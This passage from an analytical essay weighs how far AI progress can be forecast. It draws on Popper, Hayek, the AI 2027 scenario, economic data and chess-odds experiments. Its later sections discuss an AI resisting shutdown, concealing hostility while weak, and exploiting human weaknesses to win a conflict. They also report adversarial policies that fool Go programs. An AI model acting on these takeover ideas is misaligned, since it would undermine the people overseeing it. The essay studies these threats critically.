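The revision may be too large. METR's estimate of the total acceleration has a wide range and covers only one company. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but gives the 2027 milestone a somewhat below 50% chance and worries that some people are overreacting. Still, the episode shows how little one can rely on a single figure such as 75%, since an indicator that had been far behind the others in August was ahead of the scenario in November.

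### Technical and political forecasts

The scenario did much worse on China, where its political forecast failed. In "China Wakes Up", a chapter set in mid-2026, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research. The best researchers start to merge into a collective under DeepCent, and more than 80% of new AI chips go to a special zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that it would probably have heard by then if the government had combined the country's AI projects. The chapter's technical forecast was close. It places China's best models about six months behind America's, and the team estimated the real gap at about seven months.

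Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that this pattern is general. People with good records on AI built them by taking trend lines seriously when the trends implied something strange. Nardo judges that the technical forecasts in "What 2026 Looks Like" held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. AI 2027 is roughly on track technically, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another in China. Nardo adds that AI's development will increasingly depend on politics, and nobody can extrapolate a graph to learn whether the United States and China will negotiate, or whom voters will blame if they lose their jobs.

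The grader of the 2021 essay also had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society. Kokotajlo's account of the propaganda forecast suggests a reason. He extrapolated a trend in what companies found politically convenient, which they could reverse within a few years. Companies can't reverse the growth of computing power as easily, because it depends on factories and on contracts that take years to carry out.

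But the division is less clean than Nardo's lists make it look. The "mostly technical" list includes the forecasts that AI companies would earn back their training costs by 2023 and that they would shape how chatbots talk about their feelings. The first is about business and the second is at least partly about culture. If both had failed, it would have been easy to put them on the other list. Kokotajlo also foresaw a political fight over selling AI chips to China, though he put the restrictions in 2024 and they came in 2022. And several technical or industrial forecasts failed, including the ones about chip factories, game-playing and SWE-bench.

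The number of independent cases is also very small. Even if the 35 graded claims were independent, the 54% success rate would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and they are far from independent. Nardo lists the propaganda, the divided internet, the filter bubbles and the effect of AI on people's political views as four failures from the essay, but all four depend on the idea that organisations would quickly use AI to control opinion. The predictions about chatbots, written reasoning and agents likewise came from one line of thought. A fairer count might be one large success and one large failure, with the claims about China as a separate case.

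Kokotajlo wrote one of the scenarios and led the other, so the pattern could also reflect what he knows. He had followed AI research for years and had no comparable experience of party politics or the Chinese government. A specialist on China might have got the centralisation right and the training runs wrong. Someone would have to grade scenarios by people with different backgrounds to separate the difficulty of the subject from the skills of the forecaster. Readers also tend to look up old predictions that came true, so "What 2026 Looks Like" may have attracted a grader partly because it was good. AI 2027 is better evidence in this respect because its writers planned from the start to check it, though they do most of the grading themselves.

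Nardo's other evidence is that the forecasts are becoming less precise. Kokotajlo wrote the first scenario alone in 2021, for a workshop, and told a single story looking five years ahead. AI 2027 took a team months and initially looked only two years ahead, yet its writers now give wide ranges of dates and separate forecasts depending on whether companies agree to slow down. Nardo attributes this to the growing importance of politics. The writers also had a technical explanation. They could mostly extend straight-line trends through 2026, but after that they expected AI to speed up its own development, and they thought the events of 2027 might plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story. A wide range can also come from better calibration. The 2021 scenario gave no probabilities, so its precision doesn't show that Kokotajlo was more certain then.

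Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his first scenario should make people trust his second, AI 2027. He said it should count for something but not too much. AI 2027 covers fewer years than the first scenario but more technological change, from present agents to AIs that never stop learning, then to new kinds of model and finally to superintelligence. Most of those changes are still to come, and a good record on the first steps is only modest evidence about them.

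The AI Futures Project has in practice largely sided with Nardo on politics. Until August 2026, it was unclear whether the project's dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and team members had assumed different things. The team then decided that all its forecasts would assume development as fast as the technology permits. Anyone using them to predict when something will actually happen has to estimate separately how likely governments or companies are to slow it down, and by how much.

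## The case that the general course cannot be foreseen

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people cannot predict what they will discover, and therefore cannot predict the course of history. The AI Futures Project can leave politics out of its forecasts by assuming that nobody slows AI down, but it cannot leave out future discoveries, because AI progress largely consists of them. If Popper was right, broad predictions about AI may be no better founded than specific ones.

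### Popper's argument from future knowledge

Popper was attacking what he called historicism. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, quotes his definition, under which historicists assume that the main aim of social science is to predict history. Marxists were his best-known example. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper wrote there that his earlier arguments had shown only that historicism was a poor method, but that he could now refute it:

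1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

He concluded that no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction, so historicists are attempting something impossible.

The first premise is easy to accept for AI. For example, progress on several of Epoch AI's measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, and those models depended on new training methods.

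Popper supported the second premise, which is the important one, by remarking that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who had known in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have made the discovery, so it would have been part of what was known in 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof, but he said he had one. He published it in 1982, and it showed that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He meant this to cover calculating machines as well as people, so a very capable AI would have the same limitation.

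A proof that one cannot predict one's own results does not rule out a more powerful outsider predicting them, but humanity has no such outsider to consult. Popper held that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

Popper thought some social prediction was possible, such as economists predicting what will happen under stated conditions. He ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. In AI, the extent of that influence varies a lot from one question to another. New discoveries hardly affect how many chips existing factories can make next year, but they may heavily affect the abilities of the models that companies train on those chips.

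### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, developed Popper's argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. *The Unknowable Future*, on the website noah's notes, says Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which draws conclusions from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. The Times Higher Education review of the book describes prophecy as based on an inability to imagine future knowledge.

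Albert Michelson was making a prophecy in 1894 when he said that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws and facts, and that new discoveries were extremely unlikely to replace them. Within about a decade, other physicists had begun to develop quantum theory and relativity.

Michelson's prophecy was a broad prediction, since it named no person, date or number. But a prediction in 1894 that physicists would go on making fundamental discoveries would also have been broad, and it would have been right. The example therefore shows the danger of assuming that nothing important is left to find. That danger applies equally to people who expect AI research to stall and to people who think present methods will never be replaced.

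Deutsch also rejects probabilities for such questions. He writes that no good explanation can predict the outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", of something that new knowledge will significantly affect. In *Against Bayesianism*, Walker interviewed him about his opposition to the doctrine that it is always rational to represent beliefs as probabilities. On his view, someone who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by some date has no basis for any number, and the same would apply to a sceptic who gives it 1%.

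This argument is harder to accept than Popper's, because people can check probabilities against results. The median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2025 was off by less than one percentage point, although the score depended on a year of research that nobody had done when the forecasts were made. One accurate forecast could be luck. But if a forecaster's 80% predictions about research came true about 80% of the time over hundreds of questions, those probabilities would be informative, whether or not they came from a good explanation.

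Deutsch could answer that a record from ordinary years is little guide to a year in which someone makes an extraordinary discovery. This answer seems fairly strong for forecasts about the middle of the century but weak for forecasts about next year.

### Expecting a proof without having it

People can also expect a discovery without knowing what it will contain. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, many mathematicians could reasonably expect a proof, though none of them had one. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives another example, television, which some people predicted at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set.

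To predict that someone will publish one particular proof, a mathematician must already have that proof. To predict that someone will publish some proof or other, the mathematician needs only a reasonable estimate of the total probability of all the ways it could happen. If the first proof could take any of $n$ forms, with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, then

$$P(\text{someone finds a proof}) = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

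If there are a thousand possible forms and each has a 0.09% chance, the total chance is 90%, although any guess about the form would almost certainly be wrong. This resembles Vinge's argument from several routes, except that nobody has to list the routes. A mathematician could estimate the total from how often people have solved comparable problems.

The example suggests that Popper's second premise can mean two things. If it means that nobody can know the content of a future discovery, it is true more or less by definition. But his conclusion follows in full only if it means that nobody can know anything about future discoveries, including whether there will be any, and the theorem is a counterexample to that.

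Mises Wire similarly objects that Popper defines future knowledge as something people don't have now, so it is trivially true that they don't have it. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The writer would still bet that unforeseen knowledge will influence history, but denies that Popper has proved it by logic.

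But theorems are a favourable case for this reply. Mathematicians had stated the problem centuries earlier, knew what would count as a solution, and could check one when it arrived. Michelson had no comparable description of quantum mechanics to assign a probability to.

Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of discoveries and anything that depends on that content. A forecaster can test a broad prediction by asking whether it would come true whatever researchers might plausibly discover. "AI models will be better at programming next year" does well on this test because many different improvements would make it true. "Researchers will find a reliable way to control superintelligence" does badly because it depends on whether such a method exists and what it requires.

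Yudkowsky and Soares's central prediction is that people will lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. The condition protects the prediction from Popper's argument by leaving open what would happen with a substantially different method. But it also makes the prediction less informative about the future, since somebody has to judge separately how long present methods will stay in use.

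### Trends are not laws

Another of Popper's objections applies more directly to people who extrapolate trends. A scientific law holds wherever its conditions do, whereas a trend is only a fact about a particular time and place, such as a rising population in one country over one century. If the conditions behind a trend change, it can stop or reverse. Popper accepted that trends exist and can be useful to observe, but he thought a trend needs an explanation before anyone can base a prediction on it.

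METR's time horizon is a trend in this sense, because its doubling time doesn't explain what keeps it going. A scaling law is closer to what Popper wanted because it is conditional. It predicts roughly what the loss will be if a company uses a given amount of computation with a given method. It could therefore still hold after the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss record, even though the trend over time did not.

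Astronomers can turn conditional laws into dated predictions, such as the date of an eclipse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought this works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system comes close to meeting these conditions, partly because immense empty space surrounds it. AI research depends on money, politics and chip factories, and no year of it repeats an earlier one, so it does not come close.

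Farnam Street quotes Popper's example of a caterpillar. However carefully somebody watches a single caterpillar, they will not learn that it will turn into a butterfly. Biologists know it will because they have seen other caterpillars change. AI has only one history, so forecasters have to choose what to compare it with. Some choose earlier technologies, such as electricity, and others choose a contest with a stronger chess player. These comparisons lead to very different expectations.

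#### An earlier claim to know the direction but not the date

The idea that people can predict the direction of events but not their timing was part of Soviet Marxism. According to Jordan, the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin said that prediction was as possible in social science as in natural science. But because Marxists did not know the "velocity of the social processes", Bukharin said, they could predict only the direction of events, not their timing. Adam Schaff, a later Marxist philosopher, likewise said that historical laws could not predict particular events but could reveal the general direction and the result.

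In 1927 Stalin explained that certain forces were only temporarily holding back the inevitable destruction of capitalism. Capitalism has since outlived the Soviet Union.

Jordan criticizes Bukharin and Schaff for having no way to estimate the forces that might work against the outcome they expected. Someone who ignores such forces has only part of the evidence, and might have reached a different conclusion if they could have measured them. Readers can usefully ask whether the author of any broad prediction about AI is able to estimate the opposing forces. Trend forecasters have better evidence than Bukharin did, including measurements over several years, but leaving out the date doesn't by itself make a prediction well founded.

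Jordan's standard for prediction is too strict to be much help. He distinguishes lucky guesses from forecasts, which assume that the conditions behind a trend will last, and from true predictions, which people deduce from laws and known conditions. Leonardo da Vinci was sure that flying would become possible, but Jordan doesn't count this as a prediction, and by that standard hardly anyone has ever predicted an invention. Jordan's description of forecasts is more useful. A demographer assumes that the causes of births and deaths will stay much the same, which is fairly safe for the near future and less safe for each later decade.

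### Hayek's pattern predictions

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that people studying complicated systems could predict what kind of order would appear, but not what its individual parts would be like. He called these *pattern predictions*. He set out the idea in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", a 1964 essay for a volume in Popper's honour, and returned to it when he accepted the Nobel prize in economics.

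In his lecture *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) borrowed a distinction from the scientist Warren Weaver. In "unorganized" complexity, statistics can replace information about the individual elements. The melting ice cube is an example, since nobody needs to follow the molecules. In "organized" complexity, the result also depends on how particular elements connect, so averages are not enough. Hayek thought markets and societies were of this kind.

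His simplest example is a ball game between a few people of roughly equal skill. With enough information about each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, an observer could probably predict who would win. Nobody can get that information, so the result is unpredictable. But an observer who knows the rules of different games will quickly see which one they are playing and know what kinds of action to expect.

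This game resembles Yudkowsky's chess example, except that the players are closely matched. Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will beat him, though not the moves, while Hayek's observer can predict only the kind of play, not the moves or the winner. Whether people can foresee the outcome of AI development depends partly on which game it resembles more, and competition among several well-matched companies looks a lot like Hayek's.

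Prices were Hayek's main example. Economists can describe the conditions under which supply will equal demand, but they cannot calculate the resulting prices, because those depend on facts scattered among countless buyers and sellers. Vilfredo Pareto, who helped found the mathematical theory of markets, thought it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could collect all the data. Hayek also mentions sixteenth-century Spanish scholars who said that only God could know the mathematical price.

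Pattern predictions can still be false. Hayek believed that large-scale unemployment arises when wages and prices stop labour from moving to where there is demand for it. He said his theory would fail if, for example, wages rose generally, the money supply stayed constant and unemployment did not follow. But he could not use it to calculate what any wage should be. In the 1964 essay he made the same point about Darwin's theory of evolution, which can't predict what species will appear but would be in doubt if horses began giving birth to winged foals.

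Pattern predictions exclude fewer possible events than the predictions of physics, so they are harder to refute. Hayek said that studying complex phenomena requires accepting this loss of falsifiability, and in his lecture he called pattern predictions "a second best". He still preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to a pretence of exact knowledge that was likely to be false.

A pattern prediction about AI might be that the lead will keep passing among a few companies that can afford enough computation. It doesn't specify the leader in any given month, but ten years with the same leader would refute it. It would hardly help an investor choose between Anthropic and Google, but it might be quite useful to a government deciding whether to regulate one company or several.

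*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's methodology, argues that a theory of a complex system may be incomplete, so even someone with all the data could not derive a full explanation from it. Research on language models has this problem, since no theory predicts which abilities will appear at a given pretraining loss.

### People and institutions as the limit on speed

Knowledge changes history only when people use it. A drug that an AI model designs in a week has no effect on patients until someone tests it, a regulator approves it and doctors prescribe it. If these steps take years no matter what researchers discover, the pace of social change could be easier to foresee than the discoveries.

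In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, a category in which they include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species that will save or destroy humanity. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from people's adoption of those products, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

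Kapoor and Narayanan restated the view with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities.

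Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. People who take only the potential seriously are "technological determinists", who believe that superintelligence would overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, and Yudkowsky and Soares seem to belong there too. People who take only the obstacles seriously want to keep existing professions and rules as they are. STABL aims to take both seriously.

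Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Determinists say that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Their opponents reply that clinical trials cause the delay, and that AI can't simply skip them. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the opponents but ask whether trials could become faster, for instance if some drugs were tested in computer simulations.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that existing measures capture enough of what AI can do. They see a growing gap between how models perform on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Hayek similarly complained that economists often treated things as important because they could measure them. But this gap may close, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

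#### Slow diffusion is also a broad prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will spread slowly is also a forecast, though Prospect contrasts them with "AI prophets like Kokotajlo". The claim covers decades, could come true in many ways, and depends on things nobody has discovered yet, such as better ways for organisations to use AI. If Kokotajlo is a prophet under Deutsch's distinction, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be prophets too.

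Their forecast also competes with Yudkowsky's. Suppose one group is 90% sure that institutions will keep AI's effects gradual for the next thirty years, and another is 90% sure that superintelligence will abruptly transform the world or end human control of it in that time. Both can't happen, so the probabilities the evidence supports can add up to at most 100%. At least one prediction therefore deserves 50% or less, and the group making it is overconfident by at least 40 points. Both groups include well-informed people who have read much the same evidence, so an outsider has some reason to be less confident than either.

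Yudkowsky and Soares predict what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, but not when somebody will. If nobody does so for fifty years, AI could spread slowly in the meantime without contradicting them. Their disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore a little narrower, and concerns whether institutions could still set the pace once a superintelligence existed. Yudkowsky thinks they could not, because a capable agent looks for ways around obstacles, as a driver does when the road to the airport is closed. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence is the history of earlier technologies. Those technologies did not look for ways around obstacles, so that history is less relevant to superintelligence than to the AI products of 2026.

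Forecasts on both sides can also affect the events they describe. Jordan discusses self-defeating prophecies, which fail because somebody made them. If STABL helps regulators speed up drug trials, AI will spread through medicine faster than it otherwise would have, and the slow forecast will look worse. If governments ban superintelligence because Yudkowsky persuaded them it would be fatal, nobody will find out whether he was right.

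### What the US economy shows so far

People who expect rapid change can point to how much companies are spending. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that five large technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, together made capital investments of about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, more than the cash these companies bring in from their operations. He estimates the planned American data centres would require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would be larger than the booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications.

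People who expect slow change can point to the small effect that spending on data centres has had on the economy as a whole. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building them has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. He estimates that construction and the accompanying stock market boom together have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

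The economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's public model of the economy, which has 284 equations. He compared the economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP. But he assumed that companies import 75% of what they buy, and imports don't add to GDP, which leaves

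$$1.3\% \times 0.25 \approx 0.3\%$$

The full model also allows for effects such as higher interest rates, but Furman attributes the small result almost entirely to imports. If spending levels off at the rate he expects for the end of 2026, the effect on GDP would reach about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If it keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the effect would be about 0.7%. He warns that these figures come from only one model.

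Imports also explain why some claims about AI and growth sound much more dramatic than others. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 2% in the first quarter of 2026. The economist Ernie Tedeschi calculates in the Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* that spending on computers contributed 1.7 percentage points of this, or 0.4 points after subtracting imports. Each side could accurately quote a different one of these figures and give readers opposite impressions.

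None of these figures measures what the two sides most disagree about. The spending shows what companies and investors expect AI to do, and investors in earlier booms were sometimes wrong. Furman's estimate covers demand from construction and rising share prices, and deliberately leaves out any productivity gains from people using AI at work. He believes these gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

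Revenue is better evidence of use. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, which shows that customers are adopting its products quickly. This is some evidence against slow diffusion, although a company can buy a tool long before it reorganises its work to benefit from it.

Small productivity gains by late 2026 are also compatible with both views. Suppose that they were 95% likely if AI's effects are going to be gradual, and 80% likely if they are going to be abrupt but haven't started yet. Someone who began undecided between the two should now give the gradual view

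$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

or 54%. These numbers are invented, but the change would be small for any pair of similar probabilities. Productivity figures for the early 2030s could be much more informative. If models keep improving rapidly until then and output per worker still grows at its old rate, it will be hard to maintain that better AI quickly overcomes institutional obstacles.

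## Whether the chess argument applies to AI in the world

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to get around slow institutions for much the same reason that he expects Kasparov to beat him at chess. In chess, he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and that Kasparov plays far better than he does. They start with equal pieces, and neither can change the rules. Perhaps none of these conditions holds for an AI acting in the world.

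### What the AI would be trying to do

The prediction that a superintelligence would win has very little content until someone specifies what winning would be. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, a blog post about chess skill, describes an imaginary society whose brilliant players compete to play the most interesting strategies. One of the most famous chooses moves that encode the digits of π. Someone who knew only that this player was brilliant would expect to lose to them, and could easily be wrong.

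Real chess programs can also have slightly different goals from the ones people expect. Leela Chess Zero, which learned chess by playing against itself, has special versions that start without some of their pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), these versions assume that the opponent is good enough to score 50% despite the handicap. If the opening goes badly, they often allow an early draw, even against weak players they would probably have beaten.

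Nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have. Yudkowsky's reply relies on *instrumental convergence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the idea that some of the same means are useful for very different goals. An AI that wanted to make paperclips and an AI that wanted to prove theorems would both benefit from more energy, money and computers. Both would also fail if people switched them off. An observer who didn't know which of these goals an AI had could therefore still expect it to resist a shutdown and compete with people for resources.

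Chess has a limited version of this. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself the game in less than a day in 2017. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that it learned to control the centre, gain space and restrict its opponent's options, as human players do. These help with nearly any plan for checkmate, but all such plans have the same final goal, which AlphaZero's programmers chose.

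The main objection is that instrumental convergence describes what would be useful to an AI with an ambitious goal, but doesn't show that AIs will have ambitious goals. Developers don't pick goals at random, whereas defenders of the argument usually make claims about most conceivable goals. Even if 99% of conceivable goals led to conflict, a training method that produced one of the harmless 1% nine times out of ten would produce a dangerous AI only 10% of the time. An AI might also have a modest goal, such as booking a flight by Friday and then stopping, in which case seizing a power station would take far more effort than it was worth.

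Yudkowsky and Soares think that present training methods can't reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend. If they are right, the objection is much weaker. Instrumental convergence makes their case easier because they don't have to predict the AI's exact goal. But they still have to show that the AI would have a goal open-ended enough to be worth fighting humanity over.

### Games against an engine with missing pieces

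A chess player who is much stronger than their opponent can give "odds" by starting without a piece. Such games show how much material makes up for a large gap in ability.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 with various handicaps. Stockfish had an estimated rating of 3,549 and titotal about 1,100. By the Elo formula, titotal would have about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten.

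Titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual piece values, titotal started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30%. After both sides exchanged all their bishops and knights, the material would be 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

Smaller handicaps were much harder. With Stockfish missing two bishops, they won two games each. With Stockfish missing a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one. The extra rook sits in the corner during the opening, so titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms then.

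titotal concludes that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee victory, and that people might beat a much more intelligent AI if they discovered it early. It would still depend on them for electricity and computers, and "It’s somewhat hard to outthink a missile". But titotal also says that the experiment can't tell us what the equivalent of a queen would be in such a conflict.

Extra material also helps only a player who can use it. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has played many games against his students in which he started without one of his knights. At a rating of about 2,400, Kaufman broke even with students rated about 1,800, so the knight was worth about 600 points. He thinks it is worth about 1,000 when the weaker player is a master, and almost nothing among young children, who give away pieces all the time.

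#### Engines trained to play at odds

Stockfish is a poor guide to how well an engine can play with missing pieces. It chooses moves as if its opponent will reply well, and against an opponent who always did, being a queen down would be hopeless whatever it played. Leela's developers trained a version of their engine for this kind of game. They used knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play, so that Leela could learn which positions people tend to misplay (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*).

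The special versions also avoid exchanges, the opposite of titotal's method. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. He runs the programs on his home computers, and reports in the same article that they beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, at both knight and rook odds.

The results depend heavily on how long the human can think. In the table, "3 + 2" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

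| Engine | Opponent | Engine starts without | Time | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | knight | 15 + 10 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Leela, January 2025 | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | knight | 60 + 30 | lost 3.5–4.5 |
| Leela, mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | rook | 3 + 2 | won 9.5–4.5 |
| Leela, November 2025 | players rated 1,900 to 2,463 | rook | 90 + 30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
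| Leela, March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | queen (Xiong without a knight) | 3 + 1 | lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to win a prize for beating Leela at those last odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that nobody else made an even score in more than 400 games at that speed, mostly against international masters and grandmasters.

Before these versions existed, the engine Komodo Dragon had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 games against grandmasters at knight odds. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that AlphaZero without its queen would have a rating of about 1,500, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably crush it. By December 2025, a human needed to be close to international-master strength, around 2,400, to break even in fast games when Leela started without its queen. Kaufman reports in *I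 toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that Levy Rozman, an international master, won his match by only 3–2. The estimate was about 900 points too low for fast chess, although it may be closer for slow games.

Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in fast rook-odds games against top grandmasters, but at 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. It moved quickly in both, so most of the difference probably comes from the extra time its opponents had. If the same is true outside chess, people would do much better in a conflict with AI that lasted months than in one that lasted hours.

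titotal's basic point still holds, because even Leela loses if enough pieces are missing. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* includes a comment from a reader who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess. With Leela missing both bishops and both knights, this reader beat it after about nine attempts. The post also warns that the online statistics probably flatter Leela, partly because people who start winning consistently stop playing or choose a harder handicap.

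But the odds games make it hard to be confident that any particular advantage is large enough. Better training made a missing queen a much smaller handicap for an engine, and people who had judged by Stockfish would not have known this beforehand. In a first conflict with a superintelligence, people would have even less experience to go on.

Outside chess, the AI could also increase its resources before the conflict began. Readers of titotal objected that a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. A chess player, by contrast, knows that the game has started and can count the pieces. But people could have help from less capable AIs under their control. The rules of the odds matches forbid such help, and a grandmaster with an extra knight and advice from Stockfish would almost certainly beat Leela.

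### Blocked positions and exploitable Go programs

A program can have a far higher rating than any human and still misjudge positions that a beginner understands. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a game in which White has extra pieces but can't get them past the blocked pawns. Black can move the king back and forth indefinitely, so the game is a draw. Stockfish evaluates it as a win for White until its search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule, and the engine Leela does no better.

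Such positions are too rare to help a human much in an ordinary game. Stockfish's rating is more than 800 points above the human record. The post argues that an AI could similarly defeat humanity while remaining worse than people at some tasks.

Blocked positions are more useful to someone who starts with extra material. Benjamin won his first two games against Leela after reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. In the discussion below Kaufman's report on Nakamura, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a much weaker player, posted three rook-odds games he had drawn by blocking the board. In the longest, he moved his king between the same two squares for most of 125 moves. Nakamura lost seven of his fourteen games at the same odds. Someone who only needs to avoid losing may therefore have options that wouldn't help them win.

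The weakness survives partly because Stockfish's developers have little reason to remove it. They accept a change only after testing it in games Stockfish plays against itself. A reader of the post explained that detecting blocked positions hadn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity, though there had been some recent progress. The reader thought it would be fairly easy to make a slightly weaker version without the flaw.

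Go programs have a more serious weakness, because opponents can use it to win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by tricking it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

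The problem has been hard to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found variations of the same weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed such attacks among the imperfections of Go programs.

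A rating gap therefore predicts results well only against opponents who play in roughly the usual way. This limits the chess argument, but it is only partly reassuring, because attackers need many attempts to find such a weakness. titotal won about 2% of the games at rook odds. At that rate, a player has a 64% chance of winning at least once in 50 games ($1 - 0.98^{50}$), but only a 2% chance of winning the first. Developers can make many attempts while testing an AI, but people might get only one in a real conflict. An AI could also look for human weaknesses, as the odds versions of Leela in effect already do.

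### Luck, secrets and slow experiments

Chess has no dice, but luck in the world can make even a large difference in ability less decisive. If a coin toss settled half of all games, a player with a 99% chance of winning the other half would win only about 75% overall. But luck tends to cancel out over many contests. A player with a 60% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests has about a 98% chance of winning most of them. Luck would therefore protect people mainly if one or two events decided everything.

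Chess players can also see the whole board, whereas an AI in the world could not work out a well-chosen password just by thinking about it, however intelligent it was. But people might not know what the AI was preparing either, and titotal thinks that secrets, along with the chance to make allies and persuade people to switch sides, favour the more intelligent side. This seems plausible for a long conflict, but it is less clear for one in which the AI immediately needs a few secrets that people hold.

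Nobody has a complete list of possible moves in the real world, which could help the more capable side. In noughts and crosses, a careful beginner can draw against a perfect player. Chess has many more possibilities, and skill makes a much larger difference. A reader of *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggested extrapolating from these two games through Go to the real world, which has even more options.

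The essay itself emphasises that physics would limit any AI. A superintelligence would need energy from known sources, for example, and could not make a heat engine more efficient than thermodynamics allows. AlphaZero mostly rediscovered openings that humans had played for centuries, and it lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. According to the essay, a superintelligence would probably use better versions of methods that people would recognise. If this is right, people could foresee more of the path than Yudkowsky's comparison with Kasparov suggests, though not the individual steps.

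The need for experiments is another limit. AlphaZero learned so quickly because a computer can simulate chess exactly and very fast, which no computer can do for a human body or a fusion reactor. According to the essay, an AI designing a fusion plant would run imperfect simulations, then choose experiments to improve them.

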